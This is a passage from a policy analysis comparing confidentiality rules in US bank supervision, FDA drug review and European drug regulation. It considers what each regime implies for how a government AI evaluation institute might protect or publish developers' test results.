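The agencies treat CSI as government property, wherever it is. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, all CSI "remains the property of the Board", and no one who has it may disclose it or use it for an unauthorised purpose without written permission from the Board's General Counsel. The OCC's rule, quoted in Dorsey's *The Bank Examination Privilege* (2017), claims ownership in similar words.

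The bank under examination is also restricted in how it uses confidential supervisory information (CSI). The Federal Reserve lets a bank share CSI with its directors, officers and employees and those of its affiliates when business requires it. The bank may also show CSI to its lawyers and auditors. Other contractors may see it only if they need it for their work and have agreed in writing to the same limits, and the bank must keep a record of what it discloses to them.

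The bank may not show its examination report to investors, a newspaper or another bank. It also may not publish its rating, whether to contest it as unfair or to advertise it. The ban on advertising exists because if strong banks could publish their ratings, customers would start to suspect every bank that didn't.

The bank generally can't share CSI without approval, even with other government agencies. It can give the FDIC one of its own business documents containing CSI only if its contact at the Federal Reserve agrees and decides that the FDIC has a legitimate supervisory interest. For most other disclosures to agencies, the bank sends its request to the General Counsel.

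Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in January 2026 that the definition of confidential supervisory information (CSI) had become vague and overbroad, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). She complained that banks could not warn each other about fraud if the information counted as CSI, even when the warning would make them safer. The Federal Reserve was reviewing its rules and considering limited exemptions for such cases.

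AI developers would have good reason to fear a rule like this. They publish many of their own test results and discuss safety problems with customers, researchers and one another. If CAISI owned its findings as the Federal Reserve owns its own, a developer that learned of a dangerous flaw from CAISI might need permission to tell a cloud provider about it.

### Proposals to loosen the rules

The OCC has gone further than the Federal Reserve. In a proposal published in August, the OCC (2026) concluded that its current framework gives too much weight to confidentiality. Banks now need prior approval for most disclosures, but the proposal would let them share confidential supervisory information without approval in six situations, as long as sharing is necessary or appropriate for effective supervision. The recipients would include affiliates, service providers, candidates for executive posts,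 possible merger partners, trade associations and certain advisers (Meyerson and Allexon, 2026, *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues*).

The conditions get stricter the more distant the recipient is from the bank. The proposal sets no specific conditions for sharing with affiliates, because the OCC thinks their interests match the bank's. A service provider would have to be incorporated in the United States and sign a confidentiality agreement. A candidate for chief financial officer could see CSI only with the board's prior approval, and the bank could not show it to a second candidate until it had formally ended talks with the first.

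The OCC's proposal sets the most conditions for merger partners. A bank considering buying another needs to know what the examiners have found, since it will inherit the problems. The OCC admits that this need tempts banks to get around the current rule. Under the proposal, a possible buyer would have to be negotiating in good faith, use the CSI only to investigate the deal, and waive any claim against the OCC over errors in the information.

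The proposal would also narrow the OCC's claim to own non-public information. The information would be the OCC's property while the OCC holds it. Once a bank has it, the OCC's property right would extend only as far as its restrictions on disclosure. Those restrictions would still apply when the information changes hands, and someone who obtained it without authority would not be allowed to pass it on. The OCC would also delete a reference to criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure because it believes the reference has discouraged lawful sharing.

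The FDIC's proposal came first, in June. The agency's current rules have changed little in about 30 years, according to its *Disclosure of Information* (2026), and they restrict banks in some ways that the other agencies' rules do not. The proposal would let a bank share CSI for a business purpose with its lawyers, its majority shareholder, qualifying service providers and some possible merger partners, if each had signed a confidentiality agreement. Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October 2026, after the FDIC extended its original August deadline in *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026). The OCC's rule was still a proposal two weeks later.

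The proposals would mainly give banks more freedom to talk to people who already have some business with them. Neither would let the public see a bank's current rating.

### Exemption 8 and the agency's own findings

The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption, Exemption 8, for material contained in or related to examination, operating or condition reports that an agency uses to regulate or supervise financial institutions. The supervisor can withhold this material without proving that it is a trade secret or that the bank customarily keeps it private.

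Exemption 8 also avoids the doubt over whether Exemption 4 covers a score that CAISI produces itself. The government produces bank ratings too, but Exemption 8 covers them because they appear in examination reports. If Congress wanted to protect the government's own evaluations of AI models, Exemption 8 would be a more useful precedent than Exemption 4.

The exemption is broad, but the 2016 rule on foreseeable harm applies to it, as it does to Exemption 4. The Federal Reserve must also take reasonable steps to release the parts of a document that are not exempt.

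Congress has considered narrowing Exemption 8 several times. Schotland (1995), in a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, found that most attempts concerned either banks that had closed or received government help, or records of how banks complied with laws against discriminatory lending. In 1992 the Senate broadly supported a bill that would have removed the exemption for reports on failed banks, but the exemption's wording did not change.

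The campaign did win some disclosure through another statute, the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. Examiners assess how well banks do this, and their reports now have a public section, which the Federal Reserve puts in its online reading room. Supervisors can therefore publish part of an examination and keep the rest secret. Here the published part covers the bank's service to the public, while its general condition remains secret.

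### The examination privilege in court

In lawsuits between private parties, where Exemption 8 does not bind the judge, supervisors rely on the *examination privilege*, a qualified right to keep their opinions and recommendations out of litigation. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained the privilege's limits in the 1992 case.

Shareholders had sued Fleet/Norstar, a company that owned several banks in New England. They claimed that between September 1989 and April 1990, as the region's property market slumped, its officers had misled investors about the company's bad loans. The examiners' reports would help show what the officers had known. Fleet refused to hand them over because federal rules prohibited disclosure. The shareholders then went to the OCC and the Federal Reserve, which also refused.

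The trial judge ordered the agencies to produce the reports they had given to Fleet. He could not see why documents that so many people had read should be secret, and said, "Everybody has it at the bank, except the shareholders." He suggested that the agencies stop sending the documents to banks if they wanted secrecy. He also ordered them to produce the factual parts of the examiners' notes on their interviews with Fleet's staff.

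The appeals court rejected the trial judge's reasoning about the reports. Supervisors write reports so that banks can respond to them, it said, and if giving a report to the bank weakened the privilege, the privilege would soon be worthless. The court left open whether the reports had to be disclosed and sent the case back for the judge to weigh the interests properly. It upheld his order on the interview notes.

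The difference depends on the split between opinion and fact. The privilege protects an examiner's view that a bank's reserves are too small, but not the amount of the reserves. Even an opinion may have to come out if there is good cause. As Ginsburg sets out the test, the judge must consider at least five factors:

- how relevant the evidence is;
- whether the party could get other evidence;
- how serious the lawsuit is;
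- what part the government plays in it;
- whether disclosure would make government employees more timid in future.

The judge may need to read the documents privately before deciding. If some have to be disclosed, the judge can order the agency to black out passages or limit who sees them.

The court reasoned that supervision depends on continuous and informal communication, so bankers and examiners must be candid with each other. It relied mainly on earlier decisions for this and cited no evidence about how banks behave when their reports become public. The result also fits this reasoning imperfectly, because the privilege protects examiners' opinions more than bankers' factual admissions. The court ordered the agencies to produce the factual parts of the interview notes, which recorded what Fleet's own staff had told the examiners.

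If courts recognised a similar privilege for CAISI's AI evaluations, it might protect an evaluator's opinion that a developer had investigated an incident badly, but it would not protect the developer's account of what its agent did, which the developer would most want to keep from a plaintiff.

The agencies' regulations add a procedure to the privilege. Someone who wants to use the Federal Reserve's confidential supervisory information (CSI) in a lawsuit must ask its General Counsel, describe the documents narrowly and explain why other information would not be enough. The requester must also show a substantial need that outweighs confidentiality and promise to seek a court order protecting the material.

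Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank that receives a court order to testify about CSI or produce it must respectfully decline, and must continue to decline even if the court insists. The exception is an order from a federal court in a case where the Federal Reserve had the opportunity to object. The OCC has taken a similar position. In one case, a judge wanted to inspect 12 years of examination reports in private, and the OCC wrote back that it had told the bank's lawyers not to produce them because producing them would violate federal law.

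Courts do not have to accept the agencies' account of what is privileged. In a 1993 decision available from Justia, the D.C. Circuit held that a judge deciding a privilege claim may not rely only on the Federal Reserve's regulations about CSI. The judge must apply the ordinary requirements for privilege and then, if necessary, the five factors. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended* argues that secrecy is hard to preserve once a bank is in a lawsuit with a private party.

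### Lawyers' advice and other agencies

An AI developer that shows its lawyers' advice to CAISI risks waiving legal privilege, a risk Congress removed in 2006 for banks dealing with their supervisors. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a bank that gives information to a supervisor in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege it could claim against other people. The provision covers disclosures to federal banking agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, state supervisors and foreign banking authorities. If a bank gives the OCC its lawyers' opinion of a doubtful loan, a customer who later sues over the loan cannot argue that the disclosure waived the bank's privilege.

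The section does not protect the bank from the supervisor that receives the opinion. It also does not settle whether the supervisor can demand the opinion. According to Simpson Thacher (2018), a law firm that advises banks, the agencies maintain that they can, apparently because they have the power to examine banks. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view.

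That dispute hardly matters for CAISI, which cannot demand information, but the protection against waiver matters a good deal. Section 1828(x) does not cover CAISI, but a similar clause would let an AI developer share its lawyers' analysis of an incident without losing the right to withhold it from future plaintiffs. The PCII programme already gives its submitters such protection, so there is a precedent for voluntary disclosure as well as the compulsory disclosure of bank supervision.

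Under a companion provision, section 1821(t), a banking agency does not waive privilege when it gives privileged information to another federal agency. The agencies' own rules largely determine who should receive what information, which the section does not cover.

The Federal Reserve's rules let it share confidential supervisory information (CSI) with other bank supervisors, with or without a request, for legitimate supervisory or regulatory purposes. It may also send CSI to the Attorney General or the housing department in connection with laws against lending discrimination. Other agencies, including the police, must apply in writing, state the legal purpose, explain why they cannot get the information from the bank or elsewhere, and promise not to pass it on. The General Counsel then decides, and the rule does not require the bank's consent.

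A PCII submitter has more protection than a bank, because an agency that receives the information needs the submitter's written consent to use it for a collateral regulatory purpose. A bank has no equivalent right if the Federal Reserve gives its lending records to the Attorney General to help with a discrimination case.

Sharing also makes security harder, as supervisors learned to their embarrassment when intruders got into the OCC's email system. In July 2026 the agencies said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive material and would sometimes review it at the bank instead (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). This material includes diagrams of banks' computer networks and the results of tests in which hired hackers try to break in (American Banker, *Regulators answered half of banks’ data-security asks*).

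In a joint statement, the FDIC and the other two agencies promised to tell affected banks about any potential or confirmed material breach of CSI within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them. Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean quoted in American Banker, pointed out that banks will not be able to sue to enforce the promise. Whether the agencies keep it therefore depends on their wish to be trusted.

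### Why banks are candid with a supervisor that can punish them

Unlike companies in the PCII programme, which share information voluntarily, a bank has to answer its examiners. Secrecy keeps the information from depositors and rivals, but the examiners may act on anything they learn. They can lower the bank's rating, order it to raise more capital or recommend a fine.

The power to compel answers only partly explains why this works, because examiners can't easily compel a banker to share a private suspicion that a spreadsheet they demanded is wrong. For that they depend on a continuing relationship with the bank. They will return the next year, and a bank that hid a problem will have lost their trust when it next needs leeway. A bank that discloses a problem early can usually fix it without a formal order.

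CAISI has neither of these advantages in full. It cannot compel a developer to answer, and either side can end the relationship. If Congress gave CAISI the secrecy of bank supervision without its powers, a developer would still have good reason to withhold an account that might lead to enforcement. Adding PCII's limits on use might persuade the developer to share it, but those limits could also leave officials unable to do much about a danger they learned of.

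For example, a supervisor with a bank examiner's powers could ask what share of a company's experiments its AI systems run by themselves, inspect the records behind the answer, and ask again three months later. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can stop answering when the figures become important.

### What secrecy hid at Silicon Valley Bank

The main objection to supervisory secrecy is that it hides the failures of supervisors as well as those of banks. Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known recent example. The California bank, supervised by the Federal Reserve, had many technology companies as customers. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and would raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank failed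 on 10 March.

Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision. The review included CSI that the bank had not been allowed to disclose, such as its ratings and extracts from supervisory letters. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The examiners had identified several of the bank's problems before it failed. Near the end of 2021 they issued six findings on how it managed the risk of running short of cash. In the summer of 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. In November they issued a finding on how it managed interest rate risk, which caused its failure four months later.

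Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also sharply criticized the supervisors. They had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and when they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

Secrecy concealed both failures. Investors could find the bank's bond losses in its published accounts, but they could not know that examiners had been complaining about its risk management since 2021. Outsiders also could not ask the Federal Reserve why so many findings had produced so little change. A journalist or a member of Congress who knew the count was three times the average could reasonably have asked about it, although the count alone can mislead because findings range from fairly minor to serious.

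The review was candid, but publishing it was the Federal Reserve's choice. Because the agency owns the information, it can decide whether the public learns how well it did its job. Congress has reduced this conflict of interest for some failures. When a bank's failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, section 1831o(k) of title 12 requires the responsible agency's inspector general to review and report on the agency's supervision of the bank. If someone requests the report, the agency cannot use Exemption 8 to remove information about the bank.

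People who think supervisors are too harsh also complain about secrecy. Bowman said that CSI rules could shield abusive supervision, according to the ABA Banking Journal, because a bank that feels bullied cannot say so in public. The OCC concedes that its current rules make it harder for the public to understand how it supervises banks. Critics who otherwise disagree about banking can agree that outsiders cannot check what examiners do.

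### Runs, candour and the evidence on publication

Supervisors reply that publishing their criticisms could frighten away depositors and start a run on a bank that would otherwise have recovered. A second argument, made by the OCC, is that if a bank's problems could easily become public, examiners would hesitate to criticise it and the bank would hesitate to speak openly.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports the worry about runs. Depositors left within a day of hearing bad news, and they might have done the same a year earlier if they had read the examiners' findings. But secrecy did not save the bank, and it may have allowed the problem to grow until the news was much worse. Earlier publication might have pushed the managers to sell bonds or raise capital while they still could, although nobody can know whether they would have acted in time.

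Some evidence on the effects of disclosure comes from formal enforcement orders, which Congress has required bank regulators to publish since 1989. That requirement is why a final order is not CSI. In *Observing Enforcement* (2022), Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy compared enforcement before and after the change. Once orders were public, regulators issued more of them and intervened sooner. But uninsured deposits fell at banks that received orders, especially when newspapers covered them, and weak banks failed faster. The orders also contained more boilerplate.

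Both critics and defenders of secrecy can cite these results. Regulators seem to have acted more promptly once the public could see their work, as the critics would predict. Depositors did react, as supervisors feared, and the growth of boilerplate suggests that officials write more cautiously for a public audience. But formal orders come at the end of a dispute, when candour has largely broken down anyway, so the study cannot show what would happen if supervisors published ordinary findings and ratings. The 1989 law also gave regulators stronger powers, so publicity may not explain all of the change.

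The argument that confidentiality prevents runs is specific to banks. An AI developer could lose customers or investors over bad test results, but its customers have no deposits to withdraw, and a fall in sales does not usually destroy a company within days. The argument that confidentiality encourages candour applies more directly, particularly to an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation. Publishing test results that describe a weak safeguard also carries a security risk that publishing most bank ratings would not.

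Supervisors can release confidential records after a long delay. The OCC proposes to release records at least 25 years old on request, unless a FOIA exemption applies and there is also good cause to withhold them. It reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and the criticisms will have little bearing on the bank's present condition. The OCC is also considering whether to combine or anonymise the old data before release, and has asked whether 25 years is the right period.

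A 25-year age limit on secrecy would help historians but do little for accountability. If the OCC had supervised Silicon Valley Bank, its findings from 2022 would have reached that limit in 2047. The delay would be even harder to defend in AI, because a measurement of how much research a company had automated in 2026 would be useful to officials and the public within months, but only of historical interest 25 years later.

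## The US drug regulator: secrecy until approval and limits on rivals' use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases disclosure on whether it has approved a drug for sale, rather than on the age of a record. Before approval, it may refuse even to confirm that a company has applied. After approval, it must publish its reasons, often within weeks, although the company's manufacturing methods stay secret. A separate rule, *data exclusivity*, stops rivals for some years from relying on the company's trial data to get their products approved, even if the data are public by then.

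Companies give the FDA their data because they can't lawfully sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the FDA can refuse an application if the company leaves out a study it sponsored and doesn't explain the omission. The FDA should therefore see unfavourable results that a company would rather withhold. CAISI has no comparable power over developers, who can release a model without its consent.

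### The trial application

A company that wants to test a new drug on patients first sends the FDA an *investigational new drug application* (IND), with results from animal tests, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND*, the FDA does not disclose that the application exists unless its existence is already public. The data in the application are covered by the rules for marketing applications, which in most cases keep data confidential at least until approval.

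The confidentiality rules have exceptions. A patient who received the drug can request any IND safety report about its use in that patient. When researchers have permission to treat patients without their consent, for example because the patients are unconscious, anyone can request the information that the company had to file in a public docket.

Trials are less secret than INDs. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* makes it illegal for a company not to submit the information that another statute requires for a public registry of trials. A rival that checks the registry may well learn that the company is testing a heart drug, but the FDA won't give it the animal data, the manufacturing details or the agency's objections to the trial plan.

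In 2001 the FDA proposed publicly releasing safety data and plans for future studies from applications for trials of gene therapy and of transplanting animal tissue into humans, according to BioCentury's *FDA proposes IND data disclosure*. The FDA reasoned that these treatments endangered people outside the trials, because a recipient might infect others or researchers might accidentally alter genes that patients pass on to their children. The agency withdrew the proposal 15 years later, as FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Rule Proposing Public Disclosure of IND Data from Gene Therapies* (2016) reported.

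The argument about outsiders also applies to frontier AI, because an unreleased model could harm people who never agreed to take part in a test, for instance by breaking into another company's network. But the lack of a final rule after 15 years suggests that early disclosure is hard to introduce once an industry expects secrecy.

### From marketing application to approval

If the trials go well, the company applies to sell the drug. Its application includes a *clinical study report* for each trial that fully describes the trial's design, conduct and results. The FDA expects the report to have enough detail for a critical reader to judge the trial, including how the company assigned patients to groups and what it did to prevent bias.

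While the FDA is reviewing an application, it keeps the application's existence secret unless it is already public. The data stay confidential even if the company has announced the application. The FDA's commissioner may release a summary of selected data when the public needs to consider a specific question, for example at an open meeting of outside advisers. The U.S. Code requires the FDA to consult an advisory committee before it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, or to explain why it did not. Outsiders can therefore sometimes see part of the evidence while it can still affect the decision.

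The FDA must disclose much more once it approves a drug. Within 48 hours of approval, it must publish a summary of its reviewers' conclusions, unless the document needs redaction. It must also publish the *action package*, which includes the documents its staff wrote while reviewing the application. The deadline for the package is 30 days after approval if the drug's active ingredient is new. For other drugs, it is 30 days after the third FOIA request for the package.

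The public can also get reports of adverse reactions, with patients' names removed, and the correspondence between the FDA and the company. Trial protocols are available unless they contain trade secrets or confidential commercial information. These records let an outsider follow much of the argument between the company and its regulator. A bank's customers can't do this, because examiners' letters remain confidential even after the bank has fixed the problem.

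The FDA does not release the clinical study reports when it approves a drug. It releases summaries instead, and the regulation lets the company draft one of them for the FDA to revise. A researcher who suspects that the FDA misread a trial can check the agency's reasoning but can't repeat the analysis.

Under section 355(l) of title 21, anyone may request the remaining safety and effectiveness data once one of five things has happened:

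- the company has given up on the application;
- the FDA has refused it and the company has exhausted its appeals;
- the FDA has withdrawn its approval and the company has exhausted its appeals;
- the FDA has decided that the product is not legally a new drug;
- the FDA has approved the first generic copy, or could have approved one if anyone had applied.

The data can still stay closed if there are extraordinary circumstances.

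These rules can leave the public knowing less about a drug that failed than about one that succeeded. If the FDA turns down the heart drug, the company can keep its data confidential by continuing to work on the application. Another company might then run a similar trial without knowing that the first trial had harmed patients. Data on abandoned drugs can also be hard to get. The consumer group Public Citizen asked the FDA for documents on applications that companies had abandoned for health or safety reasons, and the FDA refused. Ginsburg and Garland recount the dispute in their opinions for the federal appeals court in Washington.

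The FDA keeps manufacturing methods, exact formulas, and production and sales figures confidential indefinitely, unless they are already public, or the company has abandoned the product and they no longer count as secret. However, it can release production and sales figures in a compilation that does not reveal the confidential data behind it. CAISI could likewise publish industry averages for figures on the automation of AI research. But only a few companies build frontier models, so any of them could remove its own figures from the average and learn a good deal about the others.

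### What counts as a trade secret

Section 331(j) of title 21 bars anyone from revealing, or using to their own advantage, any "method or process" that is a trade secret and was learned through the FDA's main powers. An FDA chemist who has read how a company makes its heart drug therefore can't use that knowledge to advise an investor.

The section allows disclosure to staff of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, and to courts when the information is relevant to a case under the food and drug laws. It does not authorise withholding anything from Congress. It makes no exception for agencies outside the department, so it limits onward sharing more tightly than the Federal Reserve's rules do, although for a much narrower class of information. It does not restrict what the FDA may do with the information, so if the chemist notices that the process contaminates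 the drug, the FDA can act against the company.

Section 331(j) also has no exception for warning the public, whereas the PCII programme expressly allows warnings that hide the source. *Free the Information* describes the resulting dilemma for regulators, who must protect a company's secrets but also tell people about threats to their safety. In one of its examples, from 1941, FDA inspectors discovered accidental contamination that was widespread and deadly. The FDA can usually name a dangerous product without explaining how the company makes it. A warning about AI might be harder to write if the danger came from the training method, because other developers would need to know which method to avoid.

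For years the FDA treated trial results as trade secrets under FOIA, although they are not a method or process in the ordinary sense. In 1979 Public Citizen's Health Research Group asked for records on lenses that surgeons implant in patients' eyes after removing cataracts. The manufacturers were selling the lenses while the FDA studied their safety, and had sent the agency several thousand reports of adverse reactions. The FDA withheld many of the records, defining a trade secret as any information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who do not have it.

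In 1983, an appeals court rejected the FDA's broad definition of a trade secret. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration*, Edwards (1983) defined a trade secret for FOIA as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make goods and results from innovation or substantial effort. He pointed out that the FDA's definition left nothing for the other half of Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not give an example of information that only that half would cover.

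The Justice Department's *Exemption 4* calls the ruling a "distinct departure" from what almost all courts had accepted. The FDA later adopted the narrow definition in its own rules (Code of Federal Regulations, *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential*, 2013).

The ruling did not help the Health Research Group much, because the court agreed that most of the records contained confidential commercial information and sent only some of the records back to the trial court. It reasoned that competitors could have used the manufacturers' costly research for free. A company's test results can therefore stay secret under FOIA even if they are not trade secrets, but they would lose the extra protection of a law such as section 331(j) if courts read that law just as narrowly.

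That difference would matter if Congress copied section 331(j) for CAISI. A developer's method for training a model would probably count as a secret process, at least if a court accepted that a model is a trade commodity. An incident report or a score on a cyberattack test would not, since nobody uses it to make the model. The percentage of its research that a company has automated describes how the company works, but is hardly a process. A ban limited to methods and processes would protect what rivals could copy most directly and leave most evaluation results to Exemption 4.

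Private firms that review products for the FDA face a broader ban. Section 331(y) forbids these accredited reviewers from disclosing any trade secret or confidential commercial information without the submitter's express written consent. Congress also set conditions for contractors that analyse safety data on drugs already on sale, much of it from patients' records. A contractor that belongs to a larger organisation may not share the data with the rest of that organisation without authorisation. When the contract ends, the contractor must return the data, or destroy it if returning it is impracticable. If another company buys the contractor, the government must review the contract.

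Similar conditions would address an AI developer's fear that a testing firm working with CAISI, such as Scale AI, might use what it learned to help another client.

### Evidence that the applicant never sees

Drug companies often depend on suppliers that have secrets of their own. The maker of our heart drug might buy its active ingredient from a chemical company that will not share its manufacturing process with anyone. The FDA still has to know whether the ingredient is pure.

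The chemical company can solve this by sending the details straight to the FDA in a *drug master file* and authorising the drug company, in writing, to refer to it. The drug company doesn't see the file. The FDA ordinarily reviews the file only as part of an application, and doesn't approve the file itself. The chemical company has to keep a list of everyone who may rely on the file and tell them when it changes anything.

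AI developers also have suppliers, such as cloud companies. A cloud company could describe its security to CAISI in a file of this kind, and several developers could refer to that file when CAISI asks how they protect their models. The cloud company would not have to reveal its defences to its customers, some of whom also compete with it.

### Data exclusivity

A company that copies an approved drug does not have to repeat the trials. It must show that its version has the same active ingredient and is *bioequivalent*, which broadly means the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent. The FDA then relies on what it already knows about the original. This saves money and spares patients unnecessary experiments, but it also lets the copier benefit from trials that another company paid for.

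Data exclusivity delays rivals' use of the original company's data. If a drug contains a new chemical entity, an active ingredient the FDA has not approved before, generic companies generally have to wait five years after its approval to apply, or four if they challenge one of its patents. For a *biologic*, a medicine such as an antibody or a vaccine that usually comes from living cells, the FDA can't approve a close copy that relies on the original's data until 12 years after it first licensed the original.

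These exclusivity periods are separate from patents, which can stop a rival from selling the drug at all. Exclusivity only stops a rival from relying on the original company's trial data, so a rival that runs its own full set of trials can apply at any time.

Exclusivity would work without secrecy. If the FDA published every trial result on the day of approval, doctors and researchers could read the results, but a rival could not use them to get a copy approved. This weakens the argument that regulators must hide trial data to reward companies for producing them. For chemical drugs, however, American law keeps both protections for a time. Under section 355(l), the full data become public when the FDA approves the first generic or could have approved one, which cannot happen while exclusivity blocks generics.

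The arrangement depends on the FDA's power to refuse to consider an application from a rival that copies the data. Because of that power, the rival gains little from knowing the data. AI developers need no such approval, so a developer that reads about a rival's more efficient training method can start using it the same week, and CAISI could not stop it.

Exclusivity would make more sense for safety evidence if governments began to license AI models. Suppose one developer spent millions showing that a safeguard works, and a second developer wanted a licence based on the same tests. The regulator could publish the tests immediately and still make the second developer wait, pay or run its own. But it would have to decide whether to delay the spread of a good safeguard, which is harder to justify than delaying a cheaper version of a drug.

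### When the government has to pay for breaking a promise

The Supreme Court considered both the disclosure of companies' data and their use by rivals in a case about pesticides. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get its products registered. The pesticide law let the EPA publish some of a company's data and use the data when it considered another company's application. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation. A trial court agreed and blocked those parts of the law.

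In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that data can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Monsanto's data qualified to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law. According to Boyd, companies had long argued for treating data as property because they thought the rules gave too little protection to whoever had produced the data first.

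Monsanto's right to compensation depended on what the law promised when the company submitted its data. The Court found no taking of data submitted before 22 October 1972, because the law then gave no firm assurance of secrecy. From that date until Congress amended it in 1978, the law explicitly promised to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets, and Monsanto could claim compensation if the EPA broke that promise. After the 1978 changes, companies got ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. They also knew in advance how the EPA might use and publish their data, so they could not later object to terms they had accepted by submitting it.

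O'Connor, dissenting in part, thought that publishing even the data from before 1972 would be a taking. The majority gave more weight to the wording of the promise. It also limited Monsanto's remedy to seeking money afterwards, so the company could not stop the EPA from using the data.

The decision could give AI developers the compensation that the Trade Secrets Act and the PCII statute do not provide. If Congress promised to keep training methods secret and an agency then published them, the developer would have a strong claim for their value. The claim would be weaker if only CAISI had made the promise. As Edwards noted in the eye-lens case, an agency cannot override FOIA with its own assurances of confidentiality, although such assurances can help bring information within Exemption 4.

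Under *Monsanto*, Congress can also preserve its ability to publish information by setting the terms of disclosure before collecting it. It could provide, for instance, that automation figures become public after two years. A developer that submits its figures under that rule would find it difficult to argue that publication had taken its property. If Congress promises permanent secrecy and later changes its mind, taxpayers may have to compensate developers for the figures.

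The same kind of data can be a trade secret under one law but not another. The appeals court refused to treat health and safety data as trade secrets under FOIA, and a year later the Supreme Court was willing to do so under Missouri law. The two rulings don't conflict, because Edwards had limited his definition to FOIA's Exemption 4. A lawyer drafting rules for AI evaluations should still define "trade secret" rather than leave the definition to the courts.

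### What rejected companies told the public

When the FDA decides not to approve an application in its present form, it sends the company a *complete response letter*. The letter describes the specific deficiencies the agency found, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012). The company can usually try to fix them and apply again.

For decades the FDA did not normally publish rejection letters while the drug remained unapproved. Investors and patients had to rely on what the company chose to announce. A 2015 study in the *BMJ* compared the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases left out most of the FDA's reasons and that some companies announced nothing.

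The comparison probably makes the omissions look somewhat worse than they were, since companies don't need to repeat every minor complaint about a factory in a press release. But a company that omits a safety problem can mislead people who are deciding whether to join its next trial. FDA staff conducted the study and could read the letters. Outside researchers could not have made the same comparison, which is a drawback of secrecy.

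In July 2025 the FDA began to publish its complete response letters, starting with those for drugs it had since approved. This was a modest step, because the FDA's correspondence with a company already becomes available after approval. By September 2026 its public database also contained letters on unapproved applications, according to *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (Laurent, 2026). Those letters are more useful to outsiders, who often have no other official account of why the drug was not approved.

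Publishing rejection letters before approval is also more open to legal challenge. The 2018 text of the regulation keeps all data in an application confidential until approval, apart from limited summaries, and a rejection letter may describe such data in detail. A company could cite that text to object to publication. The FDA could reply that its own criticisms are not the company's data, and it can black out passages that reveal real secrets. The practice would be legally safer if the regulation expressly allowed it.

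AI developers also write the public account of how their models were tested. A system card may describe an evaluation by CAISI in a sentence or two, and readers can't tell what the developer left out unless CAISI publishes its findings or lets someone compare them with the system card. CAISI could commission a comparison like the *BMJ* study without publishing any individual report.

### The Pfizer vaccine records

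Even when the law entitles the public to records, an agency may take years to release them. The FDA licensed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in August 2021. A group of doctors and scientists quickly filed a FOIA request for the records behind the decision, then sued to get them faster.

Vaccines come under the rules for biologics, which, like the drug rules, keep data closed before a licence is granted (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). After licensing, however, the biologics rules open the safety and effectiveness data without waiting for a rival's product. The lawsuit was therefore mainly about speed. The FDA said its staff had to check every page for trade secrets and details that could identify patients, and it proposed a monthly quota that would have taken decades to complete. In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas ordered it to work fast enough to finish most of the job in months.

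The order kept the exemptions for trade secrets and patients' privacy but forced the FDA to find enough staff to apply them. Under the eCFR's *Uniform access to records*, once the FDA releases a record to one member of the public, it generally has to make that record available to everyone, so one group's lawsuit could open the file to any researcher.

CAISI would find such an order harder to obey than the FDA did, because CAISI is much smaller. The logs of AI agents can run to many thousands of pages, and a reviewer would have to check them for the developer's secrets and for instructions that could help an attacker. If developers marked the sensitive passages when they submitted the logs, the institute would have less work to do when a request arrived. It would still have to check the marks, since developers have an incentive to mark too much.

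## European and Canadian drug regulators: publication after the decision

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the clinical study reports that the FDA usually withholds when it approves a drug. EMA evaluates medicines for the European Union and gives an opinion on each, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise it. About four months after the opinion, anyone who registers should be able to read the company's trial reports, except for passages the agency has agreed to redact. Canada has had a similar system since 2019. Both regulators keep the data confidential while they are still deciding.

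EMA releases documents on request under Policy 0043 and publishes clinical reports on its own initiative under Policy 0070.

### Release on request

Regulation 1049/2001 gives people in the EU a right to see documents that EU bodies hold. An agency may refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Policy 0043 explains how the European Medicines Agency (EMA) applies the regulation. According to Henry-Eude's *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers* (2025), a presentation by the head of EMA's transparency department, the policy covers any document the agency holds, and EMA sends the document to the requester instead of posting it online.

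EMA rarely refuses requests for documents outright. It closed 475 requests in 2025 and refused only 14, ten of them on commercial grounds, according to the *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025*. It released all or part of the requested documents in 309 cases. Most of the other requests lapsed or concerned documents the agency did not have. The figures do not separate full from partial release, so a heavily redacted report counts as a release.

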